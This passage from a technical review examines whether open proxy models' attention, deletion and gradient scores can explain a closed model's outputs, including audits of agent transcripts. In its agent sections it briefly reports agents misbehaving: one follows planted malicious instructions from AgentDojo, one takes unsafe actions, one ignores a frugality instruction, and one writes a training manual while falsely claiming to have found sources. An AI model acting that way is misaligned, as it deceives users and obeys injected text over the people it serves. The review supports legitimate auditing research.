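Replaying a transcript on a proxy gives the proxy's attention weights, and no formula converts them into the generator's weights, which a replay on the generator would recover. Models can differ even in their number of attention heads. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 (32 in each of 32 layers), while Qwen 2.5 7B has 784 (28 in each of 28 layers). Companies that sell closed models often don't publish these numbers.

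Matching heads by number would fail even between two models of the same design. A layer adds up the contributions of its heads, so swapping head 4 with head 9, along with their parameters, doesn't change what the model computes. If a company trained the same design twice, the head that copies dates might be head 4 in one model and head 9 in the other, or the copying might be spread across several heads.

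Two models can also produce the same output from different attention weights. If two earlier tokens have the same value vector in some head, weights of 0.6 and 0.1 on those tokens give the same result as weights of 0.1 and 0.6, because the head only adds up weighted value vectors.

An analyst can still compare how much attention two models give to the same stretch of text. Summing the weights over all the tokens in a sentence mostly solves the problem of different tokenisers. The analyst then has to combine the sums from hundreds of heads into one number per sentence.

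### Mean, maximum and rollout

Chlenski and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in *Surrogate Fidelity*, always reading the weights from the position where the model is about to answer. Mean attention is the average weight over all heads in all layers. Maximum attention is the highest weight that any head in any layer gives to a token. The two can rank sources differently. Suppose a model has four heads and each source is a single token:

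| Source | Weights from the four heads | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

Rollout also counts indirect routes. It averages the heads within each layer, which gives a matrix A(l) with the weight from every position to every earlier one. It then mixes this half and half with the identity matrix I, because each layer adds its result to the vector already at that position, and multiplies the layers together:

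R = M(L) · M(L−1) · … · M(1), where M(l) = ½ A(l) + ½ I

For example, a text has a source token S, a later token T and a final position P, where the model answers. In layer 1, T gives S a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while P gives all its weight to itself. In layer 2, P gives T a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1. P never attends to S directly, so its mean attention to S is zero. But T already carries information from S when P attends to it in layer 2. Rollout halves the weights for these two steps and multiplies them, which gives S a score of 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18.

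Since no token attends to a later one, each multiplication can only move weight towards the beginning of the text. Over dozens of layers, rollout scores may therefore depend heavily on a sentence's position, and this dependence would be similar in every model.

### Similar attention, different removal scores

The study could compare attention only among the five models it ran on its own hardware. It also tested whether an open model's attention predicted another model's leave-one-out scores, including those of the hosted models. The median r² values on BoolQ sentences were:

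| Aggregation | Attention of two open models | Attention and another model's scores | Attention and the size of those scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.904 | 0.002 | 0.199 |
| Maximum | 0.859 | 0.002 | 0.118 |
| Rollout | 0.861 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

The models distributed their attention over the sentences in much the same way, but that distribution explained almost none of the variation in what happened when a sentence was missing. For the hosted models alone, mean attention explained 0.001 of the variation. The other benchmarks gave similar results. Median agreement on mean attention was between 0.85 and 0.95, but no aggregation had a median above 0.053 for predicting another model's scores.

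Using a different model's attention is probably not the main cause of the failure. Correlations behave like cosines of angles, so among three variables, two correlations limit the third. If two models' attention has an r² of 0.904, and the proxy's attention has an r² of 0.002 with the generator's scores, the generator's own attention can have an r² of at most about 0.12 with those scores. This bound is rough because the two r² values are medians over different sets of pairs, but it suggests that access to a closed model's average attention wouldn't help much either.

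Part of the problem is that attention weights can't be negative. A sentence that pushes the model towards "true" with a score of +3 and one that pushes it towards "false" with a score of −3 may both receive a lot of attention. The last column of the table ignores the sign, so it is a fairer test. Mean attention explained 20% of the variation in the size of the scores, though this includes the question, which gets the most attention and has the largest effect when deleted. For passage sentences alone, the figure was 14%, or 11% after correcting for sentence length.

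The result also depends on which of the three aggregations is used. Within a single model, mean and maximum attention had an r² between 0.67 and 0.96, while rollout had an r² of at most 0.054 with either. Two analysts who replay the same transcript on the same proxy could therefore identify different sentences as the most attended, because they aggregated attention differently.

Agreement on attention was high even where removal scores differed, so it couldn't be used to tell which models or questions had similar scores. Qwen 2.5 0.5B was the outlier on predictions and removal scores, yet it attended to much the same text as the larger Qwen models. When Chlenski and colleagues sorted the questions by the Qwen models' confidence, the average agreement on removal scores within a prompt rose from 0.27 for the least confident fifth to 0.61 for the most confident. Agreement on rollout attention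 stayed at about 0.96 across all the groups.

A closed generator's attention, added up over whole sentences, may well resemble an open proxy's. The lowest agreement on mean attention across the ten model pairs was 0.747, although six pairs are within the Qwen 2.5 family and no model is larger than 14 billion parameters. Some of the agreement may also come from the prompt layout, because every model can tell the instructions, passage and question apart. The study doesn't report attention agreement for passage sentences alone. Only the provider could check the resemblance in a closed model, and confirming it would still not show which sentences the output depended on.

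### The size and direction of an internal change

Chlenski and colleagues also measured what a deletion does to the final internal vector. Let Δz be the vector with the full prompt minus the vector without the deleted segment, and v the direction that separates "true" from "false". The leave-one-out score in log-odds is then

Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

where ‖Δz‖ is the length of the change and the cosine measures how far it points along v. Two models can agree on the length and disagree on the cosine. Suppose the internal vector had only two coordinates and v was (1, 0) in both models, so that the score is just the first coordinate of Δz:

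| Deleted sentence | Proxy's Δz | Generator's Δz | Length in both | Proxy's score | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | (0, 5) | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The proxy's answer depends on A and the generator's depends on B, yet deleting A changes both models' internal vectors by the same amount, and so does deleting B. An analyst who saw only the size of these changes would conclude that the models respond identically.

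Real models have thousands of coordinates, so many more changes are possible that don't affect the answer. The highest cosines in the study were around 0.4, and most were close to zero. Across the ten pairs of open models, the median r² was 0.843 for the length of the change and 0.201 for the cosine. With single words instead of sentences, r² fell to 0.019 for the cosine but was still 0.801 for mean attention.

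The figure of 0.843 makes the models look more alike than they are, because deleting part of the system prompt changes every model's internal vector a great deal, whatever the passage contains. When the team shuffled the lengths among segments with the same role and position, r² was still 0.681. On passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 and fell to 0.046 after shuffling, so there is some overlap in which sentences change the models' internal states most.

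This length also predicted the size of other models' scores better than attention did. On passage sentences, the length of the change in one open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's scores, about three times as much as mean attention did. An analyst with a proxy can compute the length from the same deletions as the leave-one-out score. But like attention, it can't show whether a sentence pushed the model towards the answer or away from it.

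Models can agree more closely on the scores than on direction. On passage sentences, the open models' cosines had an r² of 0.137, compared with 0.394 for their leave-one-out scores. This is probably because comparing cosines weights every deletion equally. Many deletions barely change the internal vector, and for those the direction may differ between models without much effect on the score.

The models' agreement on scores appeared late in the computation. For 500 of the questions, the team applied the final readout to the internal vectors of earlier layers. Agreement on the length of the change was high from early on. Agreement on the scores stayed at or below about 0.08 over the first half of the layers and rose to about 0.40 by the end. Replacing v with a random direction gave an agreement of 0.11 at the last layer, so about a quarter of the final agreement isn't specific to the question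 of true or false.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Before today's large language models, researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using small recurrent networks with one attention layer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that the weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients. They also found that one could often change the weights without substantially changing the output, as in the earlier example of two tokens with the same value vector. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same prediction, the original weights can't be the reason for it.

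Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They argued that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that altering weights separately for each example doesn't show that a trained model would arrive at such weights. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), tested attention more directly by setting individual weights to zero. Higher weights predicted larger effects on the output, but gradients predicted them better.

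Large transformers made the dispute harder to settle, because they have so many heads to choose from. Cohen-Wang and colleagues responded in 2025 with AT2, the method with one learned coefficient per head. The score of a source s is

score(s) = Σ θ(l, h) · a(l, h, s)

where the sum runs over every head h in every layer l. The term a(l, h, s) is the attention that the head gives to the tokens of s, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient θ(l, h) is the same for every text, so AT2 has to learn it only once per model.

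For example, suppose one head gives the relevant sentence a weight of 0.50 and an irrelevant one 0.10, while another head gives them 0.05 and 0.60. Averaging the two heads ranks the irrelevant sentence first, with 0.35 against 0.275. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 1.0 for the first head and 0.1 for the second, the weighted sum ranks the relevant sentence first, with 0.505 against 0.16.

To learn the coefficients, the team used 2,000 training examples with 32 random deletions each, which took 64,000 forward passes. All heads began with equal coefficients. Training then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining sources tracked the probability of the recorded response as closely as possible.

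The team tested AT2 on summaries and answers by Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on responses by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters, where the sources included the model's own reasoning. AT2 roughly matched linear surrogates and consistently beat average attention and gradients, both at finding the five most important sources and at predicting the effects of random deletions. Average attention did quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, even though it used the same attention weights as AT2. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

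In a test on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, the team kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the models answer again. The answers improved more than when the passages were chosen by average attention or by a linear surrogate fitted to 32 deletions.

These results show that attention weights can contain good evidence about dependence, even when their average doesn't. Chlenski and colleagues tested only fixed ways of combining heads, so their near-zero figures don't rule out a better combination. But AT2 succeeds because it learns from deletions how much weight to give each head, and its accuracy doesn't show that those heads caused the output.

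AT2 also can't be trained on a closed generator, because learning its coefficients requires the generator's attention weights as well as its probabilities for altered inputs. Coefficients learned from a proxy can't replace the generator's, since they apply to the proxy's own heads. Even the broad distribution of coefficients across layers varied between models. The large coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models. An analyst can run AT2 entirely on a proxy, but this gives a fast estimate of the proxy's removal scores, which may differ from the generator's.

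### Using an open model's attention for another model's text

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution*, proposed using an open model's attention when the text comes from a closed model such as GPT-4, from a person, or from serving software that doesn't output attention weights. Their method finds the passage behind a particular phrase in an answer:

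1. Give the open model the documents, the question and the finished answer, and read the attention weights in one middle layer, averaged over its heads.
2. For each token of the answer, keep only the two highest weights on the input. Drop any document token that has no other selected token close to it. This removes much of the attention that goes to punctuation and other tokens without content.
3. Add up the remaining weights over the tokens of the phrase, and choose the passage with the highest total.

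The method also accounts for information that comes later in the sentence. In "The museum sold 40,000 tickets in 2024", the attention weights for "40,000" can't reflect the year, because the year comes afterwards. The method therefore uses a grammatical parser to find the verb, "sold", and the words that belong to it, and adds their scores to those of "40,000".

The first test compared the chosen passages with passages that people had marked as evidence. With the parser, the method was right for 93% to 94% of the phrases in the QuoteSum dataset and 78% to 85% in VERI-GRAN, depending on which open model supplied the attention. In earlier work, GPT-4 scored 90.6% and 62.1% when asked to find the evidence itself.

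The second test is more informative about proxies. Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B each wrote answers, and the team chose passages using each model's attention in turn. It then removed the chosen passage and measured how far the log-probability of the phrase fell in the model that had written it, with the preceding part of the answer held fixed:

| Removed passage | QuoteSum, text by Qwen2 | QuoteSum, text by Llama 2 | VERI-GRAN, text by Qwen2 | VERI-GRAN, text by Llama 2 |
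|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Chosen with Qwen2's attention | 6.17 | 8.09 | 3.48 | 5.79 |
| Chosen with Llama 2's attention | 6.18 | 8.13 | 3.47 | 5.76 |
| Passage with the largest fall | 6.41 | 8.49 | 4.03 | 6.60 |

The other model's attention worked as well as the generator's own. It achieved 86% to 96% of the largest possible fall from the random baseline. This is direct evidence that a proxy's attention can identify a passage that a different model's output depends on.

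The result looks very different from the near-zero figures on BoolQ, but the task is much easier. A phrase that repeats a passage almost word for word usually has one obvious source, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that both datasets focus on such phrases. They also used a separate method to select phrases that were sensitive to the context, which excludes most phrases the generator could have written from memory. Choosing one whole passage also doesn't require knowing the sign or size of a score, or the order of the other passages.

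Attention also wasn't essential to the result. On QuoteSum answers by Qwen2, passages chosen by attention produced falls of about 6.2 with the parser but only 4.08 to 4.60 without it. An older method that compares internal vectors instead of attention weights reached 5.85 to 5.97 without a parser, and it too worked about equally well with either model. The main comparison doesn't include a baseline that simply matches words, and such a baseline might also do well on near-verbatim text.

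The comparison with human labels is evidence that a passage backs up the answer. The removal test is evidence that the output depended on the passage, for two open generators of similar size. Neither test is evidence about the generator's internal computation, because Ding and colleagues didn't compare the two models' attention weights directly. The two models could attend to the same passage through different heads and different words within it.

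## Tests against evidence marked by people, including agent transcripts

Some studies of closed generators check a proxy's ranking against people's judgement. Annotators read the input and output and mark the passages they think the output is based on. The researchers then measure how high the proxy ranks those passages. This test requires no access to the generator, so it can't show whether the generator actually used them.

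### What agreement with annotators measures

In the earlier example of the memorised date, an annotator would mark the sentence that says the museum moved in 1987. The proxy would pass the test whether the generator needed that sentence or, as in this example, barely needed it. A good result shows that the proxy can find relevant evidence, but not that the generator used it.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) call an explanation plausible if it agrees with reference evidence, and faithful if it predicts how the output changes when someone alters the input. They warn that human annotations often reflect people's prior beliefs about a task rather than how the model works.

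The difference would matter less if generators mostly relied on the evidence that people mark, because a proxy that agreed with people would then tend to agree with the generator too. But the agreement has to be very close to be of much use. If the proxy's scores and the generator's scores each have a correlation of 0.8 with the annotators' marks, the correlation between the two models' scores can still be anything from 0.28 to 1. If the generator's correlation with the marks is only 0.5 and the proxy's is still 0.8, the range is −0.12 to 0.92. AttriBoT gives some reason for doubt, because its approximate scores matched human annotations better than they matched the large model's own scores.

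### Marked words in exam questions

Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini answer questions and computed the attributions on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Like ContextCite, their method hides random parts of the input and fits a linear surrogate to the changes in the recorded answer's probability. The fit gives more weight to altered prompts that are closer to the original, as measured using rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a common way of encoding each token's position. The final scores are absolute values, so a word that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

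The main test used 50 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. Picov and Goru marked the five most influential words in each question and compared their method with gSMILE, which has the closed model write new answers to altered prompts. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question.

| Measure | gSMILE, gpt-4o-mini | RoPE-LIME, Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.248 | 0.364 |
| F1 | 0.368 | 0.508 |
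| AUROC | 0.431 | 0.563 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the Jaccard coefficient. F1 combines the share of marked words that the method found with the share of the words it chose that were marked. AUROC is the probability that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

The proxy did better on all three measures, but its AUROC is close to chance. With 50 questions, the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is probably slightly above chance. The IoU is harder to judge because the value expected by chance depends on the length of the question. Two random sets of five words have an average IoU of 0.35 in a ten-word question and 0.15 in a twenty-word question.

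Picov and Goru gave RoPE-LIME and gSMILE the same number of altered prompts to isolate the effect of replacing the closed model. But the two methods also use different signals. RoPE-LIME uses the probabilities of a fixed answer, while gSMILE compares newly written answers, which differ partly by chance. The improvement could come entirely from the less noisy signal. Running gSMILE on the Qwen model would separate the two effects.

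Of the two methods, only gSMILE uses gpt-4o-mini's responses to altered prompts, but its scores matched the marked words less well. Picov and Goru compared both sets of scores with the labels but not with each other. They conclude that their results demonstrate faithful interpretability, but they didn't test whether the proxy's scores hold for gpt-4o-mini.

They also tested their method of choosing which parts to hide on HotpotQA, using the annotated supporting sentences as the reference. On examples with nine to eleven sentences, it reached an AUROC of 0.622, compared with 0.498 for deleting one sentence at a time. On examples with six to eight sentences, the figures were 0.641 and 0.447. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best settings for each group on the same examples. The test compares ways of deleting text, so it gives little evidence about whether one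 model can stand in for another.

### Audit questions about an agent's actions

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools such as a booking system and reading the results before it decides what to do next. Its transcripts can be long, and an auditor may want to know which earlier step led to a particular action.

The evidence that explains an agent's action depends on which part of the action the auditor means. When an agent cancels a flight reservation, for example, the airline's policy and the passenger's confirmation explain why it cancelled, but the reservation number came from the passenger's first message. A single set of scores for the whole action would mix the evidence for the decision with the evidence for the number.

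Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026; not the AttriBoT team) therefore made the auditor's question part of the input in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*. Their benchmark has 1,396 questions, 1,141 about transcripts from the closed model GPT-4.1 and 255 about transcripts from the open model Qwen3.5-9B. Most of the transcripts come from simulated customer service, and the rest come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the text an agent reads.

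The reference for each question lists one source (the step where the relevant information or instruction first took effect) and usually several later steps that carried it forward. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 drafted these labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 cases they both examined. Over the whole benchmark, however, reviewers flagged 17.6% of cases because another source was also plausible, and settled those by discussion.

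The method scores the steps with a small open proxy:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative action that lacks the part in question. If the auditor asks where a ZIP code came from, the alternative is to act without committing to that ZIP code.
2. The proxy reads the transcript, followed by a question about which action should come next, with the recorded action and the alternative as options A and B. The program subtracts the logit of the alternative's letter from the logit of the recorded action's letter. It then swaps the letters, repeats the calculation and averages the two results. Call this average J.
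3. One backward pass computes the gradient of J with respect to the vector of each token i. The sum of the absolute values of its entries is a(i).
4. The program multiplies a(i) by a term for the token's similarity to the auditor's question:

w(i) = a(i) · exp( R(i) / τ )

5. It adds up w(i) over the tokens of each step and divides by the square root of their number, which reduces the advantage of long steps.

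R(i) is the cosine between the token's vector and the average vector of the question's content words, and τ is a constant that sets how much this similarity matters. The choice of τ can change which token scores higher. Suppose one token has a gradient of 3 and a similarity of 0.1, and another has a gradient of 2 and a similarity of 0.3. With τ at 0.1, the value for two of the three proxies, they score 8.2 and 40.2. With τ at 1, they score 3.3 and 2.7.

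The similarity term helps to find text on the topic of the question, but it doesn't measure how the action came about. The gradient doesn't measure this directly either, because it concerns a choice between two options that GPT-4.1 never saw. Both parts of the score improved the ranking of the labelled source, as measured by the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a source in first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. Replacing an ordinary gradient with the contrast between two actions raised the mean by 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the proxy. Adding the similarity term raised it by a further 0.005 to 0.07.

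The ranking did change with the auditor's question. In 40 transcripts with different kinds of questions about the same action, the mean reciprocal rank of the original question's source was 0.671 when the team asked that question, 0.510 when they asked a vague one, and 0.355 when they asked a different one. The different question's own source had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.695 when they asked that question.

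### Proxies compared with direct prompting

The team tested three proxies on 1,041 questions about GPT-4.1's transcripts and also ran standard attribution methods on the same models. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled source first:

| Proxy | Leave-one-out | ContextCite | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 45.2% | 42.4% | 37.8% |
| Granite 3.3-2B | 32.5% | 37.6% | 57.3% |
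| SmolLM3-3B | 34.3% | 36.9% | 53.5% |

The new method also takes much less compute, with two forward passes and one backward pass per question instead of roughly 41 to 64 forward passes. But leave-one-out and ContextCite scored the whole action without receiving the auditor's question, so a low figure doesn't mean they estimated the proxy's dependence badly.

The complete system combines the three proxies. If all three rank the same step first, it chooses that step. Otherwise, Qwen3.5-4B chooses among the steps that at least one proxy ranks in its top three. The system found the labelled source for 64.5% of the questions. The team also gave several larger models the transcript and asked them to name the source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best among these models, with 60.4%. GPT-4.1, which had written the transcripts, reached 57.1%.

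The lead over Claude is not very secure. The 95% confidence intervals, 61.2% to 67.8% and 57.3% to 63.6%, overlap, and the overall figures hide large differences between kinds of question:

| What the question asks | Proxy system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| How an earlier failure led to the action | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Where a value came from | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Which policy rule governed the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
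| What led to an unsafe action | 94.8% | 98.8% |

When the team left out the cases that reviewers had flagged, the proxy system still led Claude overall, 70.4% to 67.9%. But Claude then led 66.4% to 65.0% when each kind of question counted equally.

Agreement among the proxies was a useful sign that they had found the labelled source. All three ranked the same step first for 38% of the questions, and that step was the labelled source 77% of the time.

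### The first mention and the latest mention

The weak result for values shows how a label can differ from what a generator used. In one transcript, a customer wants to change the address on an account and asks the agent to find the new address in past orders. At step 12, a tool returns an order with the ZIP code 77242. The agent uses that ZIP code to change the address on another order at step 17 and on the account at step 18. The auditor asks which step first established the ZIP code used at step 18. The correct answer is step 12, but the proxy system chose step 17.

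Step 17 is clearly the wrong answer to the auditor's question, but GPT-4.1 could still have used it to write step 18. The model had just written the whole address in step 17 and could have copied it from there. If it did, a leave-one-out test on GPT-4.1 might give step 12 a score near zero, as with the second "1987" in the museum answer.

For questions about values, 73% of the wrong answers named a later mention of information from the labelled source. Liu and colleagues explain that neither the gradient nor the similarity term shows when a piece of information first appeared. Fixing this would make the system a better audit tool, but it could also move the scores further from what the generator used in its last step.

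### Proxies that reproduce the action less often

The team used the 255 questions about Qwen3.5-9B's transcripts to compare proxies with Qwen3.5-9B itself. They gave each model the original prompts and measured how closely its actions matched the recorded ones, first by the choice of tool and then by the tool's arguments. Finally, they checked how well each model's scores identified the labelled sources.

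Models that matched the actions more closely weren't consistently better at attribution, with either the new method or leave-one-out. Two Granite models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, reproduced the actions far less often than Qwen3.5-9B did, but with the new method they ranked the labelled sources higher than Qwen3.5-9B did.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a proxy can be useful without reproducing the acting model's behaviour. Their result supports this for finding labelled evidence. It also fits the earlier point that a mismatch on the full context can't change the order of leave-one-out scores.

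The same result is evidence against using the labels to judge how well a proxy explains the generator. If agreement with the labels measured that, Qwen3.5-9B should have ranked first on its own transcripts. Granite may be better at recognising relevant steps. The comparison doesn't prove that Qwen3.5-9B ignored the labelled sources, since a gradient combined with word similarity is a rough measure of dependence even when it is computed on the model that wrote the transcript. A more direct test would compare Granite's leave-one-out scores with Qwen3.5-9B's on the same transcripts, but the study compares the models' scores only with the labels.

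The team makes modest claims about what the scores mean. They define the task as tracing an action through the visible history, "distinct from causal attribution over the acting model's internal computation". They describe the proxy as a way to propose candidates, not as an approximation of the acting model's scores.

### Transcripts scored by the model that acted

In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, to produce the transcripts and compute the scores. Because they didn't use a proxy, the study is evidence about how well a generator's own scores can match human judgement.

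The method first looks for important steps by revealing the transcript one step at a time. The gain of step i is the rise in the log-probability of the recorded action a when that step appears:

gain(i) = log p(a | steps 1 to i) − log p(a | steps 1 to i − 1)

Within the steps that have the highest gains, it then scores each sentence s by adding its leave-one-out score, called the drop, to a second quantity, the hold. With C for the transcript up to and including that step, the hold is

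hold(s) = log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C)

The hold measures how well the sentence predicts the action by itself. Adding the drop and the hold cancels log p(a | C) and leaves log p(a | s alone) − log p(a | C without s), so the sum compares the sentence with everything else in C. A sentence that another passage repeats may have a drop of zero and still get a high total, because it predicts the action well on its own.

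In one of the transcripts, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a chair that costs $1,000. The highest-scoring step was the user's message that an expensive laptop had paid for itself, and the top sentence was about how the laptop's performance had helped the user earn $800. In another, the agent fails to find a report but writes a training manual about it anyway, claiming to have found alternative sources. The user's description of the report received the highest scores.

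Five people marked the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action, and the team kept only those that all five marked. The top sentence by drop and hold was among them in 93.75% of cases, compared with 81.25% for each of leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages equal 15 and 13 out of 16, so the difference probably comes from two cases.

The match is close, but there were only eight transcripts, and the team designed seven of them to show particular kinds of behaviour. The scores also use only the transcript up to the chosen step, so in the ZIP code example, the method would score step 12 without step 17 in the context. That makes it easier to credit the first mention, but GPT-4.1 had both steps in its context when it acted.

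### Two scoring rules on the same transcripts

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, labelled 1,351 transcripts from AgentDojo and two other sets of agent tests. In each transcript, they marked the one earlier component that was the root cause of the agent's behaviour. The paper doesn't name the models that acted or the model that computed the probabilities, so readers can't tell from its results whether scores carry over from one model to another.

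They do show how much the scoring rule matters. The team compared the stepwise gain from *The Why Behind the Action* with leave-one-out scores. The table shows how often each rule ranked the labelled component first:

| Behaviour | Transcripts | Stepwise gain | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does what the user asked | 409 | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| The agent does something unsafe | 531 | 34.1% | 54.1% |
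| The agent refuses | 409 | 15.4% | 69.7% |

The rule that worked better on ordinary tasks did much worse than the other rule on refusals. A proxy could therefore look good or bad on this benchmark depending on the rule and the mix of transcripts, even if its probabilities stayed the same.

Leave-one-out did much worse when other steps came between the labelled component and the action. For refusals, it ranked the labelled component first in 94.6% of cases when that component came immediately before the refusal, and in 44.6% when it came earlier. For ordinary tasks with steps in between, it did so in 12.0% of cases. That may be worse than choosing at random, since transcripts of ordinary tasks average fewer than seven components.

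Repeated information probably explains much of this. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and the agent opens the bill and reads the amount and the account number. The user's request is the root cause of the payment, but by the time the agent pays, the rest of the transcript is enough to predict the payment, so deleting the request barely changes the prediction. The stepwise gain scores the request when it first appears and was right for 46.9% of these transcripts.

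It's also unclear how much these labels reflect human judgement. Chen and colleagues list human review among the paper's contributions, but the validation procedure they describe uses a language model to review the labels and repair the ones that fail. They acknowledge that some transcripts have other plausible explanations. If a language model chose the reference answers, a high score could partly mean that two language models select the same steps as relevant.

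## Checking an attribution by querying the closed generator

An analyst can test what a proxy's scores imply about the generator even if the provider returns only text. The analyst deletes the source that the proxy ranked first, sends the altered prompt to the generator several times, and compares the answers with answers to the full prompt. Unlike scores for a fixed text, these comparisons include the source's indirect effects. They also include its effect on any hidden reasoning, because the generator reasons again in each run.

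### A worked example

Suppose a proxy gives a high score to the sentence about the museum's move, and the closed generator's recorded answer is "1987". An analyst sends the generator the full prompt 50 times and the prompt without that sentence 50 times. In this invented example, the answer is 1987 in 47 of the 50 runs with the sentence and in 30 of the 50 without it. The proportions are 0.94 and 0.60, so the difference is 0.34. Its standard error is

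√( 0.94 × 0.06 / 50 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 50 ) = 0.077

and the 95% interval is 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.077, or about 0.19 to 0.49. This formula is rough when a proportion is close to 0 or 1. Newcombe's method, which copes better with such cases, gives 0.18 to 0.48.

The interval is well above zero, so the generator's answer depended on the sentence. But the generator still answers 1987 in 60% of runs without it, perhaps because it learned the date in training. On the logarithmic scale, the effect is ln(0.94/0.60) = 0.45. If the proxy's score was 3.81, as in the earlier example of the memorised date, the proxy correctly identified that the sentence mattered but greatly overestimated its effect.

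Detecting a smaller effect takes more runs. If deleting the sentence lowered the proportion only from 0.95 to 0.90, 50 runs of each prompt would give an interval from −0.05 to 0.15. Excluding zero would take about 210 runs of each. An interval that includes zero therefore doesn't show that a source had no effect.

The full prompt needs fresh runs too, because the recorded answer was a single draw. If that answer recurs in only 5 of 50 runs, deleting a source can't lower its frequency by much. Shilpika and colleagues avoided unusual draws by prompting a model 500 times and explaining its most frequent response. That works for studying a model in general, but not for explaining one transcript.

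At temperature 0, the 50 answers may be almost identical, so the analyst would learn little more from them than from one answer. The analyst would then miss a fall in the probability of "1987" from 0.94 to 0.60, because "1987" would still be the most probable answer.

Deleting an unrelated sentence, such as the one about free admission on Sundays, provides a control. If 1987 also becomes less common without that sentence, the generator may be reacting to the shorter text. The analyst should choose in advance which sentence to test. Someone who tests 20 irrelevant sentences can expect about one of the 95% intervals to exclude zero by chance.

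### Why this is no evidence about attention

The analyst sees only prompts and answers. Models with different attention weights can give the same answers, as explained earlier, so the analyst can't tell them apart with this test.

A negative result also doesn't show how the closed generator distributed its attention. A head may give "1987" a weight of 0.6 even if the answer would be the same without it, because another sentence contains the year. The analyst also can't infer the original attention weights from the effect of deleting the sentence, since the deletion changes the computation at every later position. A successful check supports the proxy-based attribution of the answer to the sentence, but the proxy's attention map still describes only the proxy.

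### When a deletion misleads

Redundant sources are the most common problem, as they are for leave-one-out scores. If two sentences give the year, the analyst may see an effect only after deleting both. Testing every pair among 40 sentences would take 780 comparisons, so a proxy is useful for choosing candidate sentences to delete together.

Deleting text can also make the prompt unnatural. The next sentence may begin with an "It" that refers to nothing, or the question may mention a document that is no longer there. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes replacing the text with a mask token or with words from a language model. Replacement keeps the prompt closer to its original form but changes the test. If the new sentence says that the museum moved in 1990, the generator could produce "1987" less often because of the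 false date rather than because the true one is missing.

The generator may have changed since it wrote the transcript. In the experiments by Chlenski and colleagues, Gemini changed within about two months. An analyst can request a dated version of the model, if the provider offers one, and send the two kinds of prompt in random order so that a change during the test affects both. If the recorded answer rarely recurs with the full prompt, the model, its settings or its hidden instructions may have changed. A high recurrence rate makes a change less likely but doesn't rule one out.

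Agents are harder to test because some of their actions, such as cancelling a flight reservation, can't be repeated. The analyst can send the generator the transcript up to the cancellation with the source deleted, ask for the next action without carrying it out, and count how often the generator outputs a cancellation. But this measures only the source's effect with all the later steps held fixed, and some of those steps may repeat its content. To measure the whole effect, the analyst has to restart the agent at the deleted step in a simulated booking system, whose tools may not return what the real ones did.

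### Turning new answers into scores

Counting identical answers works when the answer is a year or a yes or no. Two summaries of the same article will almost never be identical, so methods for longer text need a numerical score for how much the answer changed.

gSMILE, which Picov and Goru compared with their proxy method, uses a distance between texts. It represents each word as a vector and calculates the least total movement that turns the words of one answer into those of another. After collecting answers to many altered prompts, it fits a linear surrogate to the distances, giving more weight to prompts that are closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. The final scores rest on the behaviour of the queried model, though they measure only how much the answer changed, not whether it changed for or against a particular claim.

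*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on GPT-3.5, Claude 2.1 and Llama 3.1 70B. On ten prompts, the scores identified keywords marked as important with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the linear surrogate accounted for about 70% of the weighted variation in the distances. However, adding one token to the end of a prompt changed the set of important words, and the average overlap between the old and new sets was only 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models.

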